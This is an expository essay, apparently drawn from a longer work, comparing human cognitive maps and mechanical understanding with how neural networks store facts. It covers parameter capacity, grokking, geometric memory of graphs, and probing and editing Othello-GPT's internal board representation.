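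People's judgements of distance conflict in similar ways. They sometimes give a different distance from A to B than from B to A, and they judge a route to be longer if it has more turns. Some of their estimates make a detour shorter than the direct trip.

### A maze with two wormholes

Errors like these could come from an accurate map that people read carelessly. To test this, Warren, Rothman and colleagues, in *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), built a virtual hedge maze with eight objects, which participants explored through a headset while walking around a real 12 by 12 metre room. In one version, which no flat map can represent, two corridors contained invisible portals. When someone stepped through a portal, the software turned the maze by 90° and moved them to an identical-looking corridor 6 or 10 metres away. Participants felt themselves walking straight on and saw nothing change.

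After exploring for eight minutes, participants practised walking from a home position to each object along corridors without portals. This showed them where each object was in the real room. In the test, they walked to one object, the hedges vanished, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered another object being.

People with a single accurate map should walk towards the object's true position in the room. People with a graph that had no distances or angles should set off in no particular direction. People who added up remembered distances and turns along the shortest path, which often led through a wormhole, should take shortcuts that are off by about 45°.

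The ten people tested in this way in the impossible maze were off by an average of 37° in the predicted direction. Ten others in an ordinary version were off by an average of only 4°, although individual attempts varied widely in both groups. The impossible maze took no longer to learn than the ordinary one. Another group walked between the objects with the hedges still in place and used the shorter wormhole routes in 84% of trials.

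Participants' answers were inconsistent in ways that answers from an accurate map would not be. On such a map, the direction from A to B is exactly opposite to the direction from B to A. Participants' average directions missed this by 9° in the ordinary maze and by 75° in the wormhole maze. They could walk from home to an object without error, but when they started from another object, they headed for a spot several metres from the target.

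A second experiment tested 11 people on three neighbouring objects together. In 66% of cases, people walked in directions that fit a layout in which the object near the wormhole had swapped places with one of its neighbours.

Only one of the 31 people who walked the wormhole maze reported anything odd, a few "wrinkles" in the space. (The figure of one in fifty sometimes given includes 19 people who walked the ordinary maze.) Many of the others drew neat sketches of the maze with no crossing paths, although an accurate sketch must include some.

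Warren and colleagues excluded 13 people from the first experiment who did not learn their maze in time, so the remaining participants were better navigators than average. The researchers calculated that the participants' shortcuts were over 100 times more probable if people used a labelled graph than if they used an accurate map.

### Can a distorted map explain the same shortcuts?

That calculation leaves out maps that are inaccurate but consistent. In *Metric information in cognitive maps*, Baumann and Mallot (2023) tested whether such a map could explain the shortcuts. They described the maze as a labelled graph that included the passages through the wormholes, then had a computer search for the positions on a flat surface that best matched the labels.

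The resulting map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. In the first experiment, the map's predictions were off by 15° on average and the graph's by 12°. In the second, the map's were off by 2° and the graph's by 6°. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 10 and 11 participants, only a large difference would have been.

Baumann and Mallot measured each direction relative to the corridor where a person was standing. A distorted map can change the angles between corridors, so two directions that are not opposite in the real room can be opposite on the map. The 75° mismatch could therefore come from a consistent but distorted map, so it does not prove that people lacked a consistent map.

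Their search found two maps, and they reported the one that predicted people's shortcuts better, although the other matched the labels more closely. If the brain builds its map by fitting such labels, we need to explain why it would end up with the worse fit. A statistical score also strongly favoured the map over the graph, mainly because the map uses 82 numbers and the graph uses 162. Since most of these numbers describe the maze and were not adjusted to people's shortcuts, the score reflects compactness more than accuracy.

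Compactness matters when memory is limited. A map also makes better use of new information. If someone remeasures one corridor, only that corridor's label improves in a labelled graph, whereas in a map several places can shift, improving many distances at once.

### Two rooms that overlap

McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found that people may reject an impossible layout in favour of a possible one. They tested 64 people in a virtual space with two neighbouring rooms. For half of them, each room was 4.1 metres long inside, but together the rooms took up only 7.2 metres, so they overlapped by a metre. Nobody mentioned the overlap when asked what they had noticed about the space.

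Participants then placed the rooms' eight objects on a plan. People who had walked through the overlapping rooms drew maps that resembled an ordinary layout, which they had never seen, more than the overlapping one. The ordinary layout accounted for 86% of the variation in where they put the objects, and the overlapping layout for 75%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but differences in angles and in overall distortion were significant. People also remembered the objects in each room as forming almost a square, when they had formed a rectangle clearly longer than it was wide.

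McAvan and McNamara conclude that people formed an incorrect map rather than a flexible graph. However, testing people with a plan on a screen encourages that result, because they have to give a single flat layout. People in the wormhole maze also drew flat maps without crossings, but their shortcuts didn't fit those maps.

The results of the pointing test are less clear. On questions where the two layouts gave nearly opposite answers, people who had walked the overlapping rooms were off by 82° on average. If they had consistently used the ordinary layout, their errors should have been close to 180°. Guessing would produce an average near 82°, so many of them may have had no firm idea how the two rooms fitted together.

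Other evidence supports the idea that people adjust their memories towards a possible world. In *Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths*, Du, McAvan and colleagues (2023) had people walk along virtual hallways with three right-angled turns and then point back to the start. When a path crossed itself but the researchers hid the crossing, people pointed as if it had never crossed itself. When the headset showed a false crossing, they pointed as if the path had crossed itself. In both cases they seem to have changed the remembered lengths of the hallways to fit what they saw.

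The complexity of the space probably matters too. A person can see a whole room at once, but has to piece together a hedge maze from many separate views. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) tested 14 people in ordinary mazes and physically impossible ones. Even in the impossible mazes, people could usually find the shortest route, although their pointing was very inaccurate. At junctions in these mazes, they relied less on distance and more on whether a turn had led them to a target before, which is closer to using a set of heuristics than a map.

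The dispute over maps and labelled graphs is about two kinds of organised model. People can use either to work out answers they have never stored, but only a map guarantees that those answers are consistent with each other. The same person may use a map for a room and a graph for a city.

### Locks, zips and bicycles

Navigation mostly requires knowing where things are. Craik's small-scale model was also supposed to let people predict what will happen when something moves. People's knowledge of everyday machines suggests that their models of how things work are even less complete than their models of where things are.

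In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock.

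The students' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the devices, and fell further after the question. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In later studies, ratings fell much less when people assessed their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits, so people were overconfident mostly about mechanisms. One likely reason is that people can often see a machine's parts while they use it, and so think they remember things they would have to work out by looking.

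Self-ratings show only how people judge their own knowledge. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), Lawson tested what people know about bicycles. She gave them an incomplete sketch and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. About half got it wrong, although almost all had learned to ride. Some drew the chain around both wheels, and some joined the wheels with a bar. Either mistake would stop the front wheel from turning, so the rider could not steer.

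People also made these errors when asked to choose the correct bicycle from four pictures, so poor drawing skills cannot explain them. Errors were less common among regular cyclists and when a real bicycle was in view, but they still occurred. Anyone who mentally simulated the bicycle they had drawn should have noticed the problem, but riding seems to require very little knowledge of how the parts work together.

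### What should we expect of a machine?

Most of these people would not have a world model if it had to be complete and globally consistent, but they found new routes, knew roughly which path was shorter and inferred relations from a few general facts. By the standard of human performance, then, a world model should support useful inference and have good local accuracy, and contradictions between distant parts of it are normal. An impossible street in a map recovered from a network's driving directions is evidence that the network lacks a single accurate map, but not that it has no organised model of the city.

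A comparison with people can also understate how serious a network's errors are. The maze really did contain wormholes, so people's contradictory memories of it were partly accurate. Manhattan has no wormholes, so contradictions in a network trained on its streets can't be explained that way. The people also had eight minutes to explore, while a network may have trained on millions of routes. With that much evidence, errors that are understandable in a person could mean that the network has learned the wrong thing.

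Some differences favour people. Participants in the mazes could see and feel themselves moving, whereas a network trained on directions receives only a string of symbols. Researchers excluded people who failed to learn the maze but would count the same failure against a network. In daily life, someone who is unsure about a bicycle or a junction can look again, while a network tested without tools has to answer from its weights.

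How researchers recover a map can also affect whether it looks consistent. People's sketches of an impossible maze looked consistent, but their shortcuts through the same maze did not. If researchers rebuild a network's map from thousands of separate answers, they should compare it with a map rebuilt from people's shortcuts rather than their sketches, because people can remove contradictions as they draw.

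## How does a neural network store facts, and why would it organise them?

Neural networks organise facts even when they have plenty of room for a lookup table, and nobody has fully explained why. Many people attribute the organisation to a lack of space, which doesn't account for these cases. Their reasoning is that a language model has far too little room to keep its training text word for word, and a general pattern takes less space than a long list of cases.

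### Bits per parameter

Each adjustable weight in a network is called a *parameter*. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a parameter can hold by training small language models on random strings. No part of a random string helps to predict the rest, so a model can predict the string only by memorising it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to record and each string takes 704.

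After training the model, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string for someone who could consult the model's predictions. A token to which the model gives a probability close to 1 takes almost no bits, while one given a probability of 1 in 2,048 still takes all 11. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.

The models memorised every string when there were few, but as the number of strings grew, the total they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 5,100 strings. Each parameter was a 16-bit number, so most of its bits did not store data. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

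Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made an earlier, lower estimate. They trained networks on biographies of invented people and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, counting only the facts, not the wording. A person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun come to about 48 bits, excluding the name, and would occupy about 24 parameters. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so a network could work it out without storing it for each person.

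The networks stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The two estimates come from different tasks, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range isn't universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels and its own family of transformers. In all the studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

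### Too small for the text

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the sizes Morris and colleagues give for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 4 bytes per token, its training text takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. Morris and colleagues put the text at about 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token, which is plausible only for heavily compressed text, but even then the text is about 1,900 times too large. (The 3.6 gigabytes are an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters.)

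The model therefore can't be a complete record of its training text. It could still be a bag of heuristics, or a lookup table that covers only a small part of the text.

A table of facts also needs much less room than the text that contains them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that puts the requirement much higher, at about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the Wikidata database in 100 passes. Whether a model could hold a table of facts depends on which facts are counted and how often the training text repeats them.

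The best evidence that limited capacity encourages general learning comes from Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text. Their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. A model's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly once the training text exceeded it. One possible reason is that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them.

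The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a training passage to see whether they would complete it exactly. Models trained on very little text always did, but models trained on a great deal of text completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from general knowledge of how text continues. However, the researchers had removed all duplicates, whereas ordinary training text repeats some passages many times, which makes them easier to memorise. General knowledge of how text continues may itself consist of many narrow rules.

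### Keys and values

Language models are usually *transformers*, networks that combine two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process the activations at each token separately. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward layer works as a memory made of *keys* and *values*. Its calculation can take the form

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

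Here x is the list of activations at the current token, and each key k and value v is a list of fixed weights. For each key, the layer multiplies x by the key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. This *dot product* is large when x resembles the key. The function f then suppresses weak matches. The layer scales each value by how well its key matched and adds up the scaled values, and the sum makes some next tokens more likely. For example, if a key matched the activations for "Eiffel Tower", its value might make "Paris" more likely.

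Geva and colleagues found that keys in early layers tended to respond to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while keys in later layers responded more to topics. Many keys are active at once, so even in this account a fact isn't necessarily stored in a single entry.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where a neural network stores individual facts. They gave a network a sentence, such as one about where the Space Needle is, and added noise to the embeddings of the name so that the network no longer produced the right city. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, did the most to bring back the answer. They could also make a network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one such layer.

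Later work complicates this account. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where this kind of tracing located a fact was a poor guide to the best layer for changing it, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks without feed-forward layers could still store nearly 2 bits per parameter, given enough training. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a result by Nichani and colleagues in which attention and feed-forward layers store facts together, and the number they can store grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

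A feed-forward layer can help a network recall facts without storing them itself. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings between subjects and attributes. Each subject's embedding came to hold a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer picked out the attribute being asked for. The researchers then froze this layer and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a completely different set of pairings. The layer picked out the right attributes without further training, so it had learned a general way to select them.

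The network stored the facts as a table in its embeddings and used a shared mechanism to read it. This changes where the facts are, but it doesn't turn them into a world model. The pairings were random, so knowing one subject's attribute could not help to work out another's.

Memorising can still involve some shared learning. In experiments on one-layer transformers, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that feed-forward layers stored associations specific to each sequence, while attention layers learned reusable representations of partial sequences. These representations made new sequences easier to store, although one stored sequence doesn't reveal what another contains.

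### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Arithmetic is a better place to look for a switch from a table to an organised method, because every answer follows from a rule. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A complete lookup table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each possible sum.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 30% of these sums. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, it began to answer the remaining sums correctly too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

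By examining the weights and activations, the team worked out how the network did it. The network represents each number as an angle, so that 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 20 becomes 20/113. Adding the two rotations gives 120/113, or one full turn plus 7/113. More precisely, the network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w sets the speed of rotation, and combines two numbers with identities such as

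cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With only one speed, several answers get nearly equal scores, so the network uses a handful of speeds and adds up the scores. When the researchers removed everything except these scores from the network's output, it did better on new sums, which is strong evidence that the rotations produced the correct answers.

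The switch was less sudden than the test results suggested. The rotations developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and test performance jumped as the network lost those answers. Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks trained on the same kind of problem also arrange numbers in circles but combine them by a different calculation.

Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its training sums, so it had enough room to store them. It then switched to rotations because of *weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions with smaller weights even when there is room to spare. The result therefore still fits the idea that networks organise facts to save resources. But unlike most facts about the world, the answers to addition sums all follow from one short rule.

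### Two ways to store a ring

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues studied facts of that second kind in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). Their networks memorised which nodes of a graph were directly linked, and generally no link could be inferred from the others.

Picture twelve places in a ring, like the hours on a clock, and a network that learns only which places are next to each other. It can store these links in *associative memory*, which keeps each learned pair on its own. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of place u. The score for v as a neighbour of u is then

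score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W ≈ Σ Φ(u) ⊗ Φ(v)

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, and ⊗ turns two embeddings into a grid of numbers that links one to the other. The embeddings point in arbitrary directions, almost at right angles to each other, so all the information about the ring is in the weight matrix W. Places 1 and 2 score near 1. Places 1 and 3 score near 0, and so do places 1 and 7, although place 3 is close to place 1 and place 7 is on the far side of the ring.

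In *geometric memory*, the positions of the embeddings reflect relations among all the places, including pairs the network never saw together. The simplest version has no W:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

If the embeddings lie on a circle like the numbers on a clock face, the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Place 1 then scores 0.87 with place 2, 0.5 with place 3, 0 with place 4 and −1 with place 7. The scores reflect how far apart any two places are, although the training covered only neighbours. (Each place scores highest with itself, but networks usually learn to suppress that answer.)

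### Ten thousand paths from one centre

A *path-star* graph has many separate paths of equal length leading out from a centre. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan used these graphs to design a task that networks trained on next-token prediction would fail. The network is given the end of one path and has to write out that path, starting from the centre. The first step is hard because the network must choose the right path from all of them. After that, each node has only one possible successor.

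In the original task, the prompt described a new graph each time, and networks did no better than guessing even on small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had networks memorise one large graph in their weights. They trained the networks on every link in both directions, and on complete paths for 75% of the endpoints. They tested them on the remaining endpoints, whose paths the networks had seen only as separate links.

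Networks got up to 100% of these unseen paths right on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and 10,000 paths. A random guess at the first step would be right once in 10,000 attempts. The networks could still choose the right first step when trained on that step alone. Both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, did this.

Such success is hard to explain if the network relies on associative memory. To find the first node from the end of a path, the network would have to look up each previous node in turn, for up to ten steps, before writing anything. Learning such a chain all at once is hard because training gives no more credit for a nearly correct chain than for a completely wrong one. When the researchers froze a transformer's embeddings so that they could not come to reflect the graph, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

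Geometric memory makes the problem much easier. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, the network only has to choose the neighbour of the centre that is most similar to the given end. The embeddings had this layout. Even on paths held back for testing, the first and last nodes were closer to each other than to nodes on other paths.

Transformers trained on links in only one direction did badly on the large graphs, which may be related to the trouble language models have recalling facts in reverse. Adding blank tokens before the answer sped up learning. On a harder graph in which the paths keep branching, accuracy was well above chance but lower, especially when the test branches did not overlap with the training paths.

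### Explanations that failed

Both kinds of memory give the right answers about neighbours, so why would training produce the geometric one? Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected each, at least in its simple form.

Networks organised the graph even when they did not have to find paths. When the researchers trained networks on single links only, the first and last nodes of each path still ended up close together, clearly in the transformer and even more so in Mamba. With a little further training on first steps, such a transformer briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse. It could hardly have reached that accuracy unless the links alone had already produced a useful layout.

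It also seems to have been possible to store the links as a table. Nichani and colleagues' theory implies that a layer with embeddings of length 400 can hold roughly 400² = 160,000 associations, several times as many as the large graph has. On small graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings and trained a single layer between them, so it could only store the links as a table. The layer learned every link. When they let the embeddings change, the same set-up produced a geometric memory, even without weight decay or *dropout*, another common training rule that discourages memorising.

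Training finds the table much sooner than the geometric memory, so speed of learning doesn't explain why the geometry forms. On tiny graphs, a wide network with frozen embeddings learned the table in about two training steps, whereas the geometric layout took 100 or more. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometric layout to form in that experiment. But even at lower rates, the networks usually fitted the links associatively before they developed a geometry.

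The last explanation is that training gradually moves towards the shorter description. This works for distances between cities, where a list of coordinates is far shorter than a table of every distance. It doesn't work for a ring of twelve places, where the table is shorter because there are only twelve links. Naming one neighbour for each place takes 12 × log₂ 12, or about 43 bits. Giving each place two coordinates with six possible values each takes 2 × 12 × log₂ 6, or about 62 bits.

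If the table has to list every link in both directions, it takes 86 bits and the coordinates are shorter. But small transformers developed a geometry even when they saw each link in only one direction. The result is similar when we measure the total size of the weights instead of bits. For sparse graphs such as rings and path-stars, the table's weights are the same total size as the geometry's, or at most about twice as large. The geometry therefore saves far less space here than coordinates do for cities.

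The researchers point out that the geometric solution might still be simpler by a subtler measure of complexity, such as how sensitive the network's errors are to small changes in its weights.

### How a ring becomes a circle

To find out where the layout comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network similar to *Node2Vec*, an established method for assigning positions to a graph's nodes. The simpler network has embeddings but no matrix W between them, so it can't store an ordinary associative table. They attribute its layouts to a *spectral bias*, a tendency to keep the patterns that vary smoothly across the graph and lose the others.

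A pattern here is a set of numbers, one for each place. On the ring of twelve, one pattern rises and falls once on the way round, another does so twice, and a third alternates between +1 and −1. Replacing each number with the average of its two neighbours shrinks the first pattern to 87% of its size and the second to 50%, but leaves their shapes unchanged. The third changes sign everywhere, because each +1 lies between two −1s. Patterns that keep their shape like this are called *eigenvectors*, and the factor that multiplies each one is its *eigenvalue*, λ, which is 0.87, 0.5 and −1 for these three.

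The network's embeddings start out as a random mixture of all these patterns. If they are large and nearly at right angles to each other, the first training steps multiply each pattern by about

1 − 2η(1 − λ)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the pattern that goes round once keeps 97% of its size at each step, the one that goes round twice keeps 90%, and the alternating one keeps 60%. If these rates held for 20 steps, 58% of the first pattern would remain, 12% of the second and almost none of the third.

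As the network's predictions improve, the shrinking slows down, and it stops first for the smoothest patterns, so these survive. Another pattern gives every place the same number, so it doesn't help locate anything. On a ring, two patterns each complete one cycle, a quarter of a turn apart. Together they give each place two numbers, which are its coordinates on a circle.

The network therefore learns the overall shape of the ring from facts about neighbours. In the experiments, its embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the small graphs had nodes, yet on a ring it used only two. Earlier theories of such networks had assumed short embeddings, weight decay or training on distant pairs, but the experiments used none of these. Smooth patterns also matter most in counts of long routes through a graph, and a measure based on such counts best predicted people's brain responses to the hidden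 graph in Garvert and colleagues' study.

The explanation is incomplete even for this simple network, because part of the argument depends on a regularity that the researchers observed but could not prove. More importantly, this network cannot store a lookup table, so studying it can't explain why a network that can store one would learn a geometry instead.

Transformers had similar but less tidy layouts, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect these mix geometric and associative memory. In deeper networks, the alternating pattern often also remains, so neighbours end up far apart and places two steps apart end up close together. A cyclic graph stored this way looks disordered, but a suitable probe can still recover the ring.

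### Organised without a shortage of space

In the path-star experiments, the networks organised their facts even though a lookup table would have fitted, was quicker to find and took about as little space. At least in these cases, a shortage of space did not force them to organise. This complicates a common argument that language models understand, which is that a model can't store its training text, so it must have found the patterns behind the text, and finding those patterns amounts to understanding.

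A shortage of space doesn't guarantee organisation. When Morris and colleagues gave their models more random strings than they could hold, the models failed to memorise some of them because there was no pattern to find. Compression can still favour an organised model where the domain has a lot of redundancy, as with distances between cities or sums modulo 113. Researchers have to look at what a particular network stored to know whether this happened.

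A network's initial state and training also affect how it stores facts. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave a small network larger random starting embeddings and a low learning rate, it stored a ring purely associatively. A higher learning rate, stronger weight decay or more dropout made the result more geometric. So networks of the same design can store the same facts in either kind of memory.

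Geometric memory recalls links less precisely than a table and may produce false links between nodes with similar embeddings, much as people misjudge where Reno is because they rely on what they know about states. Changing one fact may also disturb others, because they share a layout.

All of this evidence comes from artificial graphs with simple shapes and from small or medium-sized networks trained from scratch. In ordinary text, a name may be several tokens long, the same relation appears in many wordings, and most facts are mixed with other material. Language models have had mixed success at combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step, so it is unclear how much of their factual knowledge has this kind of geometry.

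## What do researchers find when they look for a world model inside a network?

Researchers find organised representations that networks use to work out their answers. They also find that networks often build and read these representations with many narrow rules. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Othello, where researchers can calculate the exact position after every move and so know what a world model of the game should contain.

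### A network that saw only moves

Othello begins with four discs in the middle of an 8 by 8 board. Black and White take turns adding a disc, which must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a record of who played where doesn't show who owns each square now.

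Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the middle four. The model was given no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

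After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move 5% of the time.

To check whether the network had memorised whole games, the researchers trained another network without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. It predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen. A table of complete games could not do this, but a bag of heuristics could, because a rule about a few neighbouring squares works whatever the opening was.

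### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than the 27–29% error of the same probes on an untrained network. More powerful probes, which were small neural networks, did much better. At the best layer, they were wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

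Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains why this result did not convince her. The activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves so far, which a powerful probe could decode and turn into a board by itself. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because training might have made the list easier to decode.

Intervening on the network gives better evidence. Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the edit in each later layer, since those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

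The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. A table of legal games would have no entry for these boards, so the network must have worked out the legal moves from the board the researchers had written into its activations.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board after all. They changed only the labels, classifying each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. The probe's accuracy reached 99.6%, while a linear probe for black and white never got above 75%.

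A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let t be +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. The colour of the disc is then

colour = s × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe only adds up activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Even if it could read both s and t perfectly, it could not multiply them together. The probe for black and white failed because the researchers had chosen labels that suit a person watching the board, while the network's own labels swap with every turn.

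A linear probe is too weak to decode a list of moves and replay the game, so this result largely answers Mitchell's objection. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

It also made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength of the edit. The network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average after the researchers changed a disc's owner this way, and 0.02 after they erased a disc. Without the edits, both figures would have been about 2.7.

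### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't work out the current position by replaying the game one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to process them.

Nanda and colleagues worked out part of the network's method. Attention in the first layer collects the squares that players have already used, which is enough to tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some parts of the attention layers use only one player's moves and others only the opponent's, which fits the network's "mine" and "theirs" labels. A probe could also detect which discs had just changed colour.

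Working out who owns an occupied square is harder. In 2024, a group of student researchers proposed that the network does this with a bag of heuristics. Mitchell describes two of the rules they found in individual neurons. One applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the same player. This is right if the disc on A4 trapped its neighbours in that row, but it can be wrong if it trapped discs along another line. The other treats B4 as empty if nobody played there before A4 was played, which is wrong if somebody plays there afterwards.

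The students conjectured that the network adds up many rules like these. Some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell points out that such a collection could not easily adapt to a 10 by 10 board, whereas a person who knows the rules of Othello easily could. She suspects that people form more abstract models because their memory and speed are limited, and that large networks have enough capacity to do without them. The networks that memorised graphs geometrically are a counterexample to her idea about large networks, because they organised their facts despite having room for a lookup table.

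If the students are right, Othello-GPT has an organised representation of the board but produces it in a disorganised way, apparently without a compact version of the rule for flipping discs. The representation still counts as a world model, because the network uses it to work out legal moves.

### Rules that read the board

The step from the board to the legal moves also involves many small rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a short decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the layer where this worked best, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

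A typical rule would be that one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opposing disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc. The empty square is then always a legal move, so the rule is exact rather than heuristic. Any program that finds legal moves has to check lines like this. A network with many narrow rules may therefore be using a bag of heuristics, or it may have split an exact rule into separate cases.

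To test whether these neurons matter, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that could make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for the diagonal and looked at positions where only the diagonal made the move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions. In positions where only the row made the move legal, this happened in 0.8%. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in over nine-tenths of the positions where only the diagonal made it legal, so the network must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal.

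The network may also have a shortcut for finding legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first became readable. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need the full position. Yet when the researchers edited the network's internal board in late positions, the predictions still changed to match, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

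### Seven language models

The results so far all come from one small network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models predicted illegal moves 8–17% of the time after training on 2 million random games, and every model fell below 0.1% after training on the full set of roughly 20 million. Models pretrained on language usually did no better than models trained from scratch, and often did worse.

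The models were much worse at producing two moves in a row than one. Even with the full set of games, their error rate was 2.8–6.2%. It would be about 0.2% if the second move were as easy as the first.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations directly, without training a probe to read the board. They found that a single linear map could turn one model's activations into a close match for another's. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It shows that different designs learn something similar, but similar heuristics could also produce similar activations. The edits to the board remain better evidence that a network uses the board.

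### Two games in one network

A harder test of organisation is whether a network can reuse its model of the board for a different game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with one of several variants.

The simplest variant kept the same rules but shuffled the symbols for the squares. The probes for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 between matching directions (1 would mean identical). Applying a single rotation to all the directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best rotation of random directions. The researchers then gave the network a game in the ordinary symbols and rotated its activations partway through. It then predicted the correct moves in the shuffled symbols, which means the network had learned one representation of the board and used it for both sets of symbols.

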